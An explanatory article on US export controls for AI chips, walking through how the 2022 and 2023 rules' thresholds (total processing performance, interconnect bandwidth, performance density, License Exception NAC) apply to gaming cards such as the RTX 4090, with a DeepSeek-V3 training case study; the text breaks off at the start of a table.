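# Export restrictions on gaming GPUs and the choice of controlled performance metrics

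## How US chip export controls work and how a graphics card is measured

US export controls on AI chips are licensing rules that limit which processors companies may send to China and some other countries. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which have thousands of small arithmetic circuits that work at the same time. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images in video games, but the same kind of chip now trains and runs most AI models. The first rules, from October 2022, covered data-centre chips. Since October 2023 the controls have also covered the fastest gaming graphics cards, beginning with the GeForce RTX 4090. Its maker, the American company Nvidia, has over 80 per cent of the desktop GPU market and over 90 per cent of the data-centre GPU market, according to figures in Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues' *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter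 GPUs?* (2026).

The rules identify restricted chips by numerical thresholds rather than by product name. Whether a gaming card needs a licence therefore depends on which of a chip's several properties the regulator chooses to measure.

### Licences and the control list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US chip export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Each entry in its control list describes a type of product in technical terms and gives the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence, meaning government permission for a particular sale. Most trade needs no licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that only a small percentage of US technology exports to China is controlled or restricted.

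The entry for advanced computing chips is 3A090. Its text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), follows the list's usual layout: the reasons for control (here "regional stability" and anti-terrorism), a table of destinations, the available exceptions, and then the technical description with its thresholds. The description covers chips, although exporters mostly ship cards and servers. Parallel entries cover equipment containing a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds, so in practice a graphics card's legal status depends on its GPU.

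An exporter who needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application under a policy set in advance. BIS normally grants the licence under a presumption of approval and refuses it under a presumption of denial. A presumption of denial discourages many companies from applying, so BIS expected about 100 more applications a year when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from that presumption to case-by-case review.

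Licence exceptions let a sale go ahead without a full licence if the exporter meets certain conditions. The most important one for gaming cards is License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), under which the exporter notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days for an answer. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company's products without publishing anything, by sending the company a private "is-informed" letter.

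"Export" means sending hardware out of the United States, and the same rules apply to re-exporting it from one foreign country to another or transferring it between parties inside a foreign country. BIS took the position in 2009, and repeated it in 2014, that renting computing time on a chip that stays where it is did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The agency did not begin to restrict the shipment of chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies until November 2026.

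### Destinations, and chips made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China and, for export control purposes, Hong Kong. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) counted 22 countries in the group. Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way. Applications to send controlled chips to any of these places face a presumption of denial, except for the chips that BIS opened to case-by-case review for China and Macau in January 2026.

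In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to groups D:1 and D:4, which cover countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns, except those also in partner groups A:5 and A:6. Buyers had reportedly been using third countries to get chips to embargoed ones. BIS wanted to monitor shipments to the added countries more than to stop them, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of approval for destinations outside D:5 and Macau. That presumption does not cover a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. If a buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in D:5 or Macau, the exporter needs a licence wherever the buyer is located, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated in May 2026.

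In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same document added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be sent on to other countries. Companies with US headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter files reports.

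US export controls can apply to a graphics card that never enters the United States. Nvidia designs its GPUs there, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of its recent ones, and other firms in Asia mount them on cards. Under the foreign direct product rule, a good made abroad is subject to US regulations if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American design software and manufacturing tools, so the rule covers nearly everything they make that also meets the performance thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips even as it withdrew the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

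### Why a gaming card can run AI

A GPU draws each frame of a game by performing much the same short calculation for millions of pixels. These calculations don't depend on one another, so the chip can do thousands of them at once. The core of a neural network is matrix multiplication, which can also be done in parallel because each number in the result is a separate sum of products. A conventional processor is much slower at both jobs because it is built to do a few complicated things in sequence.

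Del Sozzo and colleagues trace how Nvidia also added circuits meant for AI over time. In 2006 Nvidia replaced the specialised units of earlier graphics chips with a uniform set of general-purpose cores. In 2016 it added hardware support for 16-bit numbers, which suit AI better than the longer numbers used in scientific computing. The largest change came in 2017 with tensor cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers. A first-generation tensor core multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in a single clock cycle, a total of 64 multiply-and-add operations.

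Nvidia soon added tensor cores to its gaming cards as well, because games can use them. Its upscaling software runs a small neural network on these cores to turn a low-resolution image into a sharper one, which takes less computation than drawing every pixel in full. Nvidia therefore could not remove the AI hardware from a gaming card without making the card worse at games.

Nvidia's gaming and data-centre lines also share designs. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the L40, a data-centre card, both belong to the Ada Lovelace generation. The lines used to differ in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs and games do not, but that would be a poor way to tell them apart today. The B300, Nvidia's top data-centre chip of 2025, has so few 64-bit units that Del Sozzo and colleagues drop it from their 64-bit trend line. Most gaming cards still lack the fast memory and fast chip-to-chip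 links of the large data-centre models.

### What a rule can measure

*Throughput* is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second, usually given in trillions. The figure means little without the bit length, which is the number of binary digits used to store each value. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less circuitry, so halving the bit length usually doubles the throughput. AI models work well with 16-bit numbers, and often with 8-bit or 4-bit ones.

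Datasheets tend to give two throughput figures, dense and sparse. The dense figure assumes that the chip does every multiplication. The sparse figure relies on a shortcut that Nvidia introduced in 2020. If at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, the tensor cores can skip them, which doubles the advertised speed. Many real models do not have this pattern of zeros, so the sparse figure overstates the chip's speed on them.

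*Memory capacity* is how much data fits in the chip's own memory, in gigabytes. *Memory bandwidth* is how many gigabytes per second the chip can move to and from that memory. Both depend heavily on the type of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor and have a very wide connection to it. Graphics memory (GDDR), which is slower and costs less, sits in separate chips around the processor on the circuit board. Nvidia has used HBM in its main data-centre GPUs since 2016. Its desktop cards still use GDDR, as do some of its data-centre cards, such as the L40. BIS also controls the export of HBM as a component. For this control, any memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package counts as HBM, whatever industry standard it follows.

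*Interconnect bandwidth* is how many gigabytes per second a chip can exchange with other chips. Every graphics card has a PCIe connection, the general-purpose slot that links it to the rest of the computer. NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs, is much faster. On the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020, it carries 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, compared with 64 for PCIe. The RTX 4090 has only PCIe.

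*Die area* is the size of the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. BIS counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. It uses this area to calculate performance density, a measure it introduced in its October 2023 rule.

Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter who wants case-by-case review of a sale to China must state the chip's throughput score, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, peak power consumption and the capacity of the memory packaged with it. An independent US laboratory must also check the chip's technical capabilities before it ships.

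### Total processing performance

The main yardstick in 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP). It combines throughput and bit length in one number:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why MacTOPS is multiplied by 2. For most chips, "2 × MacTOPS" is the throughput listed on the datasheet. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

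The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The first threshold in 3A090 is 4,800, which corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so the A100 exceeds it by 4 per cent.

Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different number format. At 8 bits the A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. When formats give different scores, BIS uses the highest. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the B300 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a score of 36,000, and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, which gives 56,000, so its TPP is 56,000. The calculation uses only dense figures. With the sparse figure, the A100 would score 9,984.

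TPP is calculated from a chip's theoretical maximum processing rate, which the Bureau of Industry and Security assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its literature. Real programs often run below that rate, but a customs officer or compliance lawyer can work out the score from a brochure without running anything, and can add up scores across machines. The November 2026 rule on data centres uses such a total, setting its threshold for computing power supplied to Chinese companies at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 2,400 A100s. But TPP doesn't measure memory or the links between chips, which matter more than arithmetic for some AI work.

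### Which quantity limits which task

Training creates a model by processing enormous amounts of text and adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is the use of the finished model. For a language model, it has two stages: the chip first processes the user's prompt, then generates the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

Different parts of the chip limit the speed of the two stages. To process one token, the chip performs roughly two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so generating a token for a single user requires about one operation per byte read. The original A100 can read 1,555 gigabytes and perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 200 operations per byte. Its arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time during single-user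 generation, because the chip cannot read weights fast enough to keep them busy.

When a chip processes a prompt, all of the tokens are available at the start, so it can load each weight once and apply it to every token. For a 2,000-token prompt, that gives 2,000 operations per byte, far more than the arithmetic circuits can keep up with. Training works on large batches of text in the same way. Throughput therefore usually limits training and prompt processing, while memory bandwidth usually limits text generation.

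This gives a rule of thumb for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each occupies 16 gigabytes, which the card must read from memory for each token it generates. A card with a memory bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes per second therefore cannot generate more than about 62 tokens per second, however high its TPP. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each shrinks the model to 4 gigabytes and raises the limit to 250 tokens per second. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, so the card needs to read only that fraction. Actual speeds are below the limit, partly because the card must also read stored data from the conversation so far.

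The ceiling applies to output for a single user. If a commercial data centre generates answers for 100 people at once, the chip uses each weight it loads for all 100. Total output can then rise until arithmetic speed or memory capacity becomes the limit, since each conversation takes up memory. The more requests an operator can bundle together, the less memory bandwidth limits its total output.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic throughput. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that, for the fastest Nvidia data-centre GPU of each year since 2007, 16-bit throughput grew by 68.7 per cent a year and memory bandwidth by 29.6 per cent. As a result, TPP is a less reliable guide to how fast a chip generates text than it would have been ten years ago.

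Interconnect bandwidth matters once a job needs more than one chip. A model too large for one card's memory has to be split over several, which pass intermediate results to each other for every token. In training, a common method gives each GPU its own share of the text, and after every step the GPUs must combine their corrections to the weights. For the 8-billion-weight model, those corrections come to 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending them once takes half a second over the A100's PCIe slot, at 32 gigabytes per second in one direction, and about a twentieth of a second over NVLink. Engineers can hide some of the delay by overlapping it with computation, but in a cluster of thousands of chips, slow links still leave much of the computing capacity unused. A single card running a model that fits in its memory hardly needs the link.

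## The October 2022 rule: throughput combined with interconnect speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first version of 3A090 on 7 October 2022, and it took effect for chips two weeks later. The rule relied on the difference between chips that work alone and chips that work in a cluster, so a chip needed a licence for China only if it was fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. The RTX 4090 met the first condition but fell far short of the second.

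By then the US government had restricted sales of Nvidia's main data-centre products to China by private letter. On 26 August it told the company that sales of the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China needed a licence, according to a timeline that Burke and Benson compiled for the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose up to $400 million of expected sales that quarter. The October rule replaced the restriction on named products with a published test that applied to every manufacturer.

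### The two-part test

The Bureau of Industry and Security set two thresholds, and a chip had to reach both:

- an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions and all of the chip's inputs and outputs
- a throughput score of 4,800, on the measure that BIS later renamed total processing performance (TPP)

BIS defined the score more tightly a year later, but the scores of the chips discussed here did not change. Both thresholds closely match the A100's figures. Kendler (2022) told exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that BIS had targeted only the most advanced chips and supercomputers then in existence.

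The interconnect condition covered any speed that a chip could be programmed to reach, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by selling a fast chip with a software limit that the buyer might remove. The condition did not count traffic between a chip and its working memory. The RTX 4090 moves about 1,000 gigabytes per second to and from its memory and would have exceeded the interconnect limit if that traffic had counted.

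BIS added an interconnect condition because large training runs depend on fast links between chips. With slow links, a buyer needs more chips or more time to train the same model. BIS was also worried about supercomputers used to design weapons, which depend on fast links too. The October rule therefore restricted supplies to any Chinese supercomputer that could perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second within a set physical volume.

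### The A800 and H800

Nvidia responded by slowing the interconnect without reducing the chips' AI computing speed. Reuters reported on the first such chip, the A800, a month after the rule was released. Nvidia said that production had begun in the third quarter and, with the rule's wording in mind, that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. The H800 followed in March 2023. Nvidia would not say how it differed from the H100, but said the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it.

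*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the H800's NVLink bandwidth as 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900 on the H100. Nvidia had made a smaller cut for the A800, from 600 to 400. The throughput scores did not change. *All In*, a 2023 analysis by Goujon and Kleinhans for the research firm Rhodium Group, lists 4,992 for both the A100 and the A800, and 15,832 for the H100.

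Because the rule counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs, the PCIe connection has to be added to NVLink:

| Chip | Throughput score | NVLink (GB/s) | NVLink plus PCIe (GB/s) | Licence needed for China, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 528 | No |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | None | 64 | No |

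The H800 shows the weakness of restricting only chips that met both conditions. It had more than three times the throughput of the A100, the chip on which BIS seems to have modelled its thresholds. Chinese companies could still buy it without a licence, because the rule set no limit on throughput for chips whose links stayed below 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could choose which property to reduce, and it chose interconnect speed, which its customers could more easily do without. Intel also released a cut-down version of its AI processor within months, as Goujon and Kleinhans note.

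Zhao and colleagues also attribute a further cut to the H800, in 64-bit arithmetic, to regulation. The chip test did not require this cut, because only a chip's highest score counted. The more likely reason is the supercomputer restriction, since about 1,500 H100s reach its 64-bit threshold. AI training hardly uses 64-bit numbers, so the cut barely affected AI companies.

### Why the RTX 4090 passed

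Nvidia released the RTX 4090 on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS announced the rule. The card performs about 661 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a score of 5,285. That is 10 per cent above the threshold and 6 per cent above the A100's score.

However, it has only a PCIe connection, which reaches about a tenth of the interconnect threshold. The previous top gaming card, the RTX 3090, had an NVLink connector but still reached only about 177 gigabytes per second, including PCIe. Games had largely stopped using more than one card at a time, and Nvidia dropped the connector from the next generation.

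The RTX 4090 fell under a lower entry in the control list, which began at 8 trillion operations per second or 150 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth. That entry required licences for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, but did not restrict ordinary sales to China.

### Training DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The technical report on the language model DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of what a company could do with the slower chips. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight. The first stage covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU hours, or a little under two months. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 GPU hours, and the final tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

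At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The figure covers one successful run and excludes the cost of all earlier research and test runs. The finished model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024, on a range of standard tests.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of the weights are in small sub-networks called experts. A typical layer has 256 experts from which the model picks eight for each token, plus one that every token uses. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so in each of these layers the GPUs had to send tokens to the chosen experts and then send the results back. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the computation. If the chips had done one after the other, their arithmetic circuits would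 have been idle about half the time.

The engineers attacked the problem from several sides:

- **Overlap.** A scheduling method called DualPipe pairs two pieces of work, so that the GPU computes on one while the data for the other is in transit. DeepSeek reports that this hid nearly all of the communication between experts.
- **Routing.** Each token could go to experts on at most four of the eight servers. A token crossed the network between servers once for each server, and NVLink then passed it on to the right GPUs inside.
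- **Dedicated circuits.** DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks to manage the traffic. It wrote its own low-level code so that these blocks would interfere less with the ones doing the computing.
- **Shorter numbers.** Tokens travelled to the experts in 8-bit form, which halved the data compared with 16 bits. Most of the matrix multiplication also ran at 8 bits. In trials on smaller models, this changed the training error by less than 0.25 per cent.

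DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique in which several GPUs share each matrix multiplication. The GPUs must then combine their partial results inside every layer, which Zhao and colleagues say was inefficient for training because of the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. Without tensor parallelism, DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

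### How much the slower links cost

A clean measurement would need the same training run on H800s and on H100s, so the evidence here is indirect. How busy the chips were can, however, be estimated from the published figures. Zhao and colleagues put the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3 at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for 14.8 trillion tokens. Dividing that by 2.664 million GPU hours gives about 386 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is 39 per cent of the H800's 16-bit peak and just under 20 per cent of its 8-bit peak.

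NVLink accounts for at most part of the shortfall. Large training runs fall well short of peak speed on full-speed chips too, and the heaviest traffic in this run was between servers. That traffic goes through separate network cards, at 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, and Nvidia's cut to the H800 did not affect them. Each DeepSeek server had eight of these cards, as many as Nvidia's own H100 servers.

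The slower NVLink inside the servers had some capacity to spare. DeepSeek measured its usable speed at 160 gigabytes per second in one direction, 3.2 times the speed of the network. NVLink could therefore pass a token to an average of 3.2 experts within a server in the time the network took to deliver it there. With eight experts spread over four servers, it needed to reach only two per server on average, so a full-speed NVLink would probably have helped DeepSeek little with this part of the work.

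The remaining drawbacks are modest. The 20 processor blocks set aside for communication are 15 per cent of the chip, and an H100 cluster running the same model would also have needed some of them. DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism in training, and its engineers had to spend a good deal of time on custom software. This evidence comes from one very capable team that designed its model around the hardware. A company that used standard software, or a model without a mixture-of-experts design, may well have faced larger drawbacks.

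The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reached a similar view more than a year before DeepSeek published. In October 2023 it wrote that certain chips the original rule did not cover could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did. It cited public reporting, industry comments and information from the intelligence agencies, without giving a measurement. The passage names no products, but officials told reporters that the revised rule would cover the A800 and H800.

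The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the speed of the links between them. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. They do not specify the constraints, though BIS had ended legal purchases of new H800s more than a year before the model came out.

### The case for an interconnect threshold

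The best argument for the original test is that it separated gaming cards from the main AI training chips, which throughput alone could not do. The RTX 4090 has a higher throughput score than the A100, so any throughput limit that catches the A100 also catches the gaming card. But the A100 has ten times the interconnect bandwidth. A slow link doesn't affect gaming, but it slows every training step on a large cluster. Kendler said that BIS had drawn the rule narrowly to minimize its effect on ordinary commerce. For gaming cards it succeeded, because Chinese shops could sell Nvidia's fastest card and Nvidia had no reason to make a slower one for them.

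Another reason the rule failed to restrict the A800 and H800 was that BIS set the interconnect limit too high. A limit of 200 gigabytes per second would have caught both chips and still left the RTX 4090 far below it. Nvidia would then have had to cut interconnect speed much further, which would have slowed clusters of its chips considerably more. BIS had used a lower figure, 150, in the entry for less advanced chips.

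A lower limit on interconnect speed would still have had flaws. In 2023 Nvidia released the L40S, a data-centre card with a throughput score of about 5,860 and no NVLink. It passed the test as easily as the RTX 4090 did, because link speed shows whether a chip suits tightly connected clusters, not whether the buyer runs a data centre. Chips with only PCIe can also still work together through network cards. PCIe itself gets faster too, with the H100's connection having twice the bandwidth of the A100's, so a fixed limit set just above today's gaming cards would eventually catch later ones.

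An interconnect limit also does little to restrict inference with models that fit on a single card, but it can slow inference with very large ones. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a system with one expert per GPU and network links of 50 gigabytes per second could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user of DeepSeek-V3. With the 900-gigabyte-per-second links of Nvidia's later 72-GPU systems, the maximum rises to about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical limits, but they suggest that fast links have become more valuable for running the largest models since BIS wrote the test. BIS removed the interconnect condition in October 2023 to counter workarounds, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, but in 2025 it again limited interconnect bandwidth on some data-centre chips.

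## The October 2023 rule and the RTX 4090

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new version of 3A090 with no interconnect condition. The RTX 4090 had fallen outside the first version only because its links to other chips were slow, so its throughput score of 5,285 now put it over the limit. BIS exempted slower gaming cards entirely and gave exporters of the RTX 4090 a lighter procedure than a full licence. From 17 November, they had to notify the US government and wait for an answer before shipping the card to China.

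### The new thresholds

The new entry uses two metrics, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined TPP more precisely after a commenter complained that the 2022 rule did not explain what counted as an "operation". Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic silicon made on an advanced process.

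The new text of 3A090 contains no interconnect limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in its press release that it had removed the limit. However, BIS wrote in one of its replies to public comments that it was keeping the interconnect parameter.

3A090 now has two tiers. The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers somewhat slower or less dense chips. For a data-centre chip going to China, the two tiers work out as follows:

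| TPP | No requirement under 3A090 | Notification (3A090.b) | Full licence (3A090.a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

These limits amount to a minimum chip size. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs more than 1,500 square millimetres of logic silicon to have a density below 1.6. Chip factories can print a single die of at most about 860 square millimetres, so any single-die data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more needs at least a notification. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 needs no licence or notification if its die is larger than 625 square millimetres.

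BIS did not explain how it chose 5.92, but it probably based the limit on the A100 again. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives the chip a performance density of 6.04, 2 per cent above the limit.

### Why BIS added performance density

BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together equalled a restricted one. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below the limit of 4,800, and four of them could do as much arithmetic as an H100. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, more than three times the density limit.

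This protection ends at a TPP of 1,600. If Nvidia cut the H100 into ten pieces, each would have a TPP of about 1,583 and would need no licence at any density. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its analysis of the rule that exporters have to add up the performance of all the chips on a circuit board. Nvidia therefore could not put the ten pieces on one card, and the buyer would have to connect ten separate cards.

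CSET treats performance density mainly as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. It suggests that officials wanted to control smaller data-centre chips by lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600. On its own, that threshold would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and many gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. The density condition let BIS exclude the discontinued chips, and a separate exemption covered the gaming chips.

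CSET's reading fits the structure of the rule better than BIS's explanation does. The lower TPP threshold covers the smaller chips, and the density condition exempts some of them. For example, Nvidia's V100 data-centre GPU, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 815 square millimetres, for a density of 2.5. The L4, a data-centre GPU from 2023, has a slightly lower TPP of about 1,940, but its die is only 295 square millimetres, so its density is 6.6. Under 3A090, an exporter can send the V100 to China without a licence but needs a full licence for the L4.

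Density does track energy efficiency, which matters to a data-centre operator. The L4 and V100 are about equally fast at 16-bit arithmetic, but the L4 draws 72 watts and the V100 up to 300, so a large computation uses much less electricity on the L4. However, the V100 generates text faster because it reads 900 gigabytes per second from its memory, compared with 300 for the L4. With an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits, a single user can get at most about 56 tokens per second on the V100 and 19 on the L4. The V100 also has the NVLink interconnect, which the L4 lacks. A regulator worried about memory bandwidth or interconnect speed would have restricted the V100 first.

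Manufacturers can also lower a chip's density without going back to an older process, by disabling some of its arithmetic circuits. TPP falls while the area stays the same, so density falls in proportion. CSET reports that Kendler, the BIS official responsible for export rules, clarified at a briefing in November 2023 that the area includes the whole advanced logic die, with its caches, but not separate memory stacks.

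### Note 2 and the data-centre criterion

A TPP threshold of 1,600 would have caught most of Nvidia's current gaming range. BIS avoided this with Note 2 to 3A090, which exempts a chip if it meets two conditions:

- its maker has not designed or marketed it for use in data centres
- its TPP is below 4,800

The exemption also covers products that contain the chip, so a gaming computer with an exempt graphics card needs no licence under the parallel entries for computers.

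Under Note 2, whether a gaming card is controlled depends only on its TPP, not its performance density. Cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall under 3A090.a, and those below are exempt. A card reaches the threshold at 600 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits.

The text of 3A090 does not define "designed or marketed". CSET expects BIS and compliance lawyers to consider whether the chip has features meant for data centres, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection, and whether the company promotes it for data centres in press releases, datasheets and other public material.

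Unlike TPP and density, the data-centre criterion therefore depends partly on what a company says about its product. One advantage is that a company that wants to sell thousands of chips to cloud providers has to tell them the chips are suitable, which is hard to do without leaving evidence. But the criterion does not measure what a buyer can do with the card, and Nvidia often uses the same chip design for data-centre and gaming cards. The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, both use Nvidia's AD104 design. Only the L4 needs a licence, although the gaming card is about a third faster at arithmetic.

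### Working out the status of a card

Nvidia's datasheet for the RTX 4090 lists 1,321 trillion "AI" operations per second, the sparse figure at 8 bits. The dense figure is half as large and gives a TPP of 5,285, which is 10 per cent above the limit for the exemption in Note 2. The card's performance density of 8.7 does not affect whether it qualifies.

The RTX 4080, the next card below the RTX 4090 when both came out in 2022, performs about 390 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits. Its TPP is 3,119, and its die measures 379 square millimetres, which gives a density of 8.2. That is well above the 5.92 threshold, so it would need a full licence if it were a data-centre product. It is exempt because Nvidia sells it for gaming and its TPP is below 4,800.

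The L4 performs about 242 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, well under half as many as the RTX 4090. Nvidia sells it for data centres, mainly for running models and processing video, so Note 2 does not apply. Its TPP is above 1,600 and its density above 5.92, which puts it in 3A090.a.

The table adds some other Nvidia products for comparison, using datasheet figures.

| Product | Sold for | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Needed for China, November 2023 |
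|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Notification |
| RTX 4080 | Gaming | 3,119 | 379 | 8.2 | Nothing |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 2,566 | 295 | 8.7 | Nothing |
| A100 | Data centres | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Full licence |
| L40 | Data centres | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | Notification |
| L4 | Data centres | 1,940 | 295 | 6.6 | Full licence |
| V100 | Data centres | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Nothing |

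The L4 has the lowest TPP in the table but is one of the two products that need a full licence. The L40 is faster but needs only a notification, because its die is twice as large and so its performance per unit of area is lower. This outcome makes more sense as a way to stop a Chinese company from buying thousands of small, efficient cards in place of large ones than as a way to restrict the most powerful products.

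### License Exception NAC

BIS introduced License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for what it called "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). The exception covers gaming products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but it also covers data-centre chips in the lower tier, such as the L40. Exporters cannot use it for data-centre chips in 3A090.a.

An exporter shipping an RTX 4090 to China under the exception needs a written purchase order, unless the card is a commercial sample. At least 25 days before the shipment, the exporter submits a notification through BIS's online licensing system. BIS reviews it with the other export control agencies, and on the 25th day the system shows either a refusal or a confirmation number, which the exporter enters on the customs filing. One notification covers all shipments under the same purchase order.

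Exporters cannot use NAC for military users or purposes, or for companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive US goods. If BIS refuses a notification, the exporter can still apply for a full licence, but applications for China faced a presumption of denial.

The paperwork is light. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year to take 950 hours, or roughly 19 minutes each. Uncertainty is a bigger problem for a company that makes cards in large numbers. BIS did not publish the standard by which it would judge notifications, and CSET, which calls the procedure an "expedited license", describes the standard as unknown. A manufacturer could not know in advance whether BIS would approve an order for 10,000 gaming cards from a Chinese distributor supplying shops.

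### The same card in different countries

The notification requirement applied only to China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. NAC also covered shipments to countries listed for national security or missile technology concerns, such as Vietnam, but exporters did not have to notify anyone of those shipments. Shipments to Britain faced no country-based requirement.

It was less clear how the rule applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. CSET concluded that exporters did not need a licence to send them gaming cards. In its examples, an exporter could send an RTX 4090 to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam or a ByteDance subsidiary in Britain.

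In April 2024, BIS issued corrections to the rule that split NAC in two (Federal Register, 2024). According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Computing Items*, NAC now covers exports that require a notification, including those to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever the companies are located. A new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), took over the exports that need no notification, such as those to a Vietnamese company in Vietnam.

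| Buyer of an RTX 4090 | November 2023, as CSET read the rule | After April 2024 |
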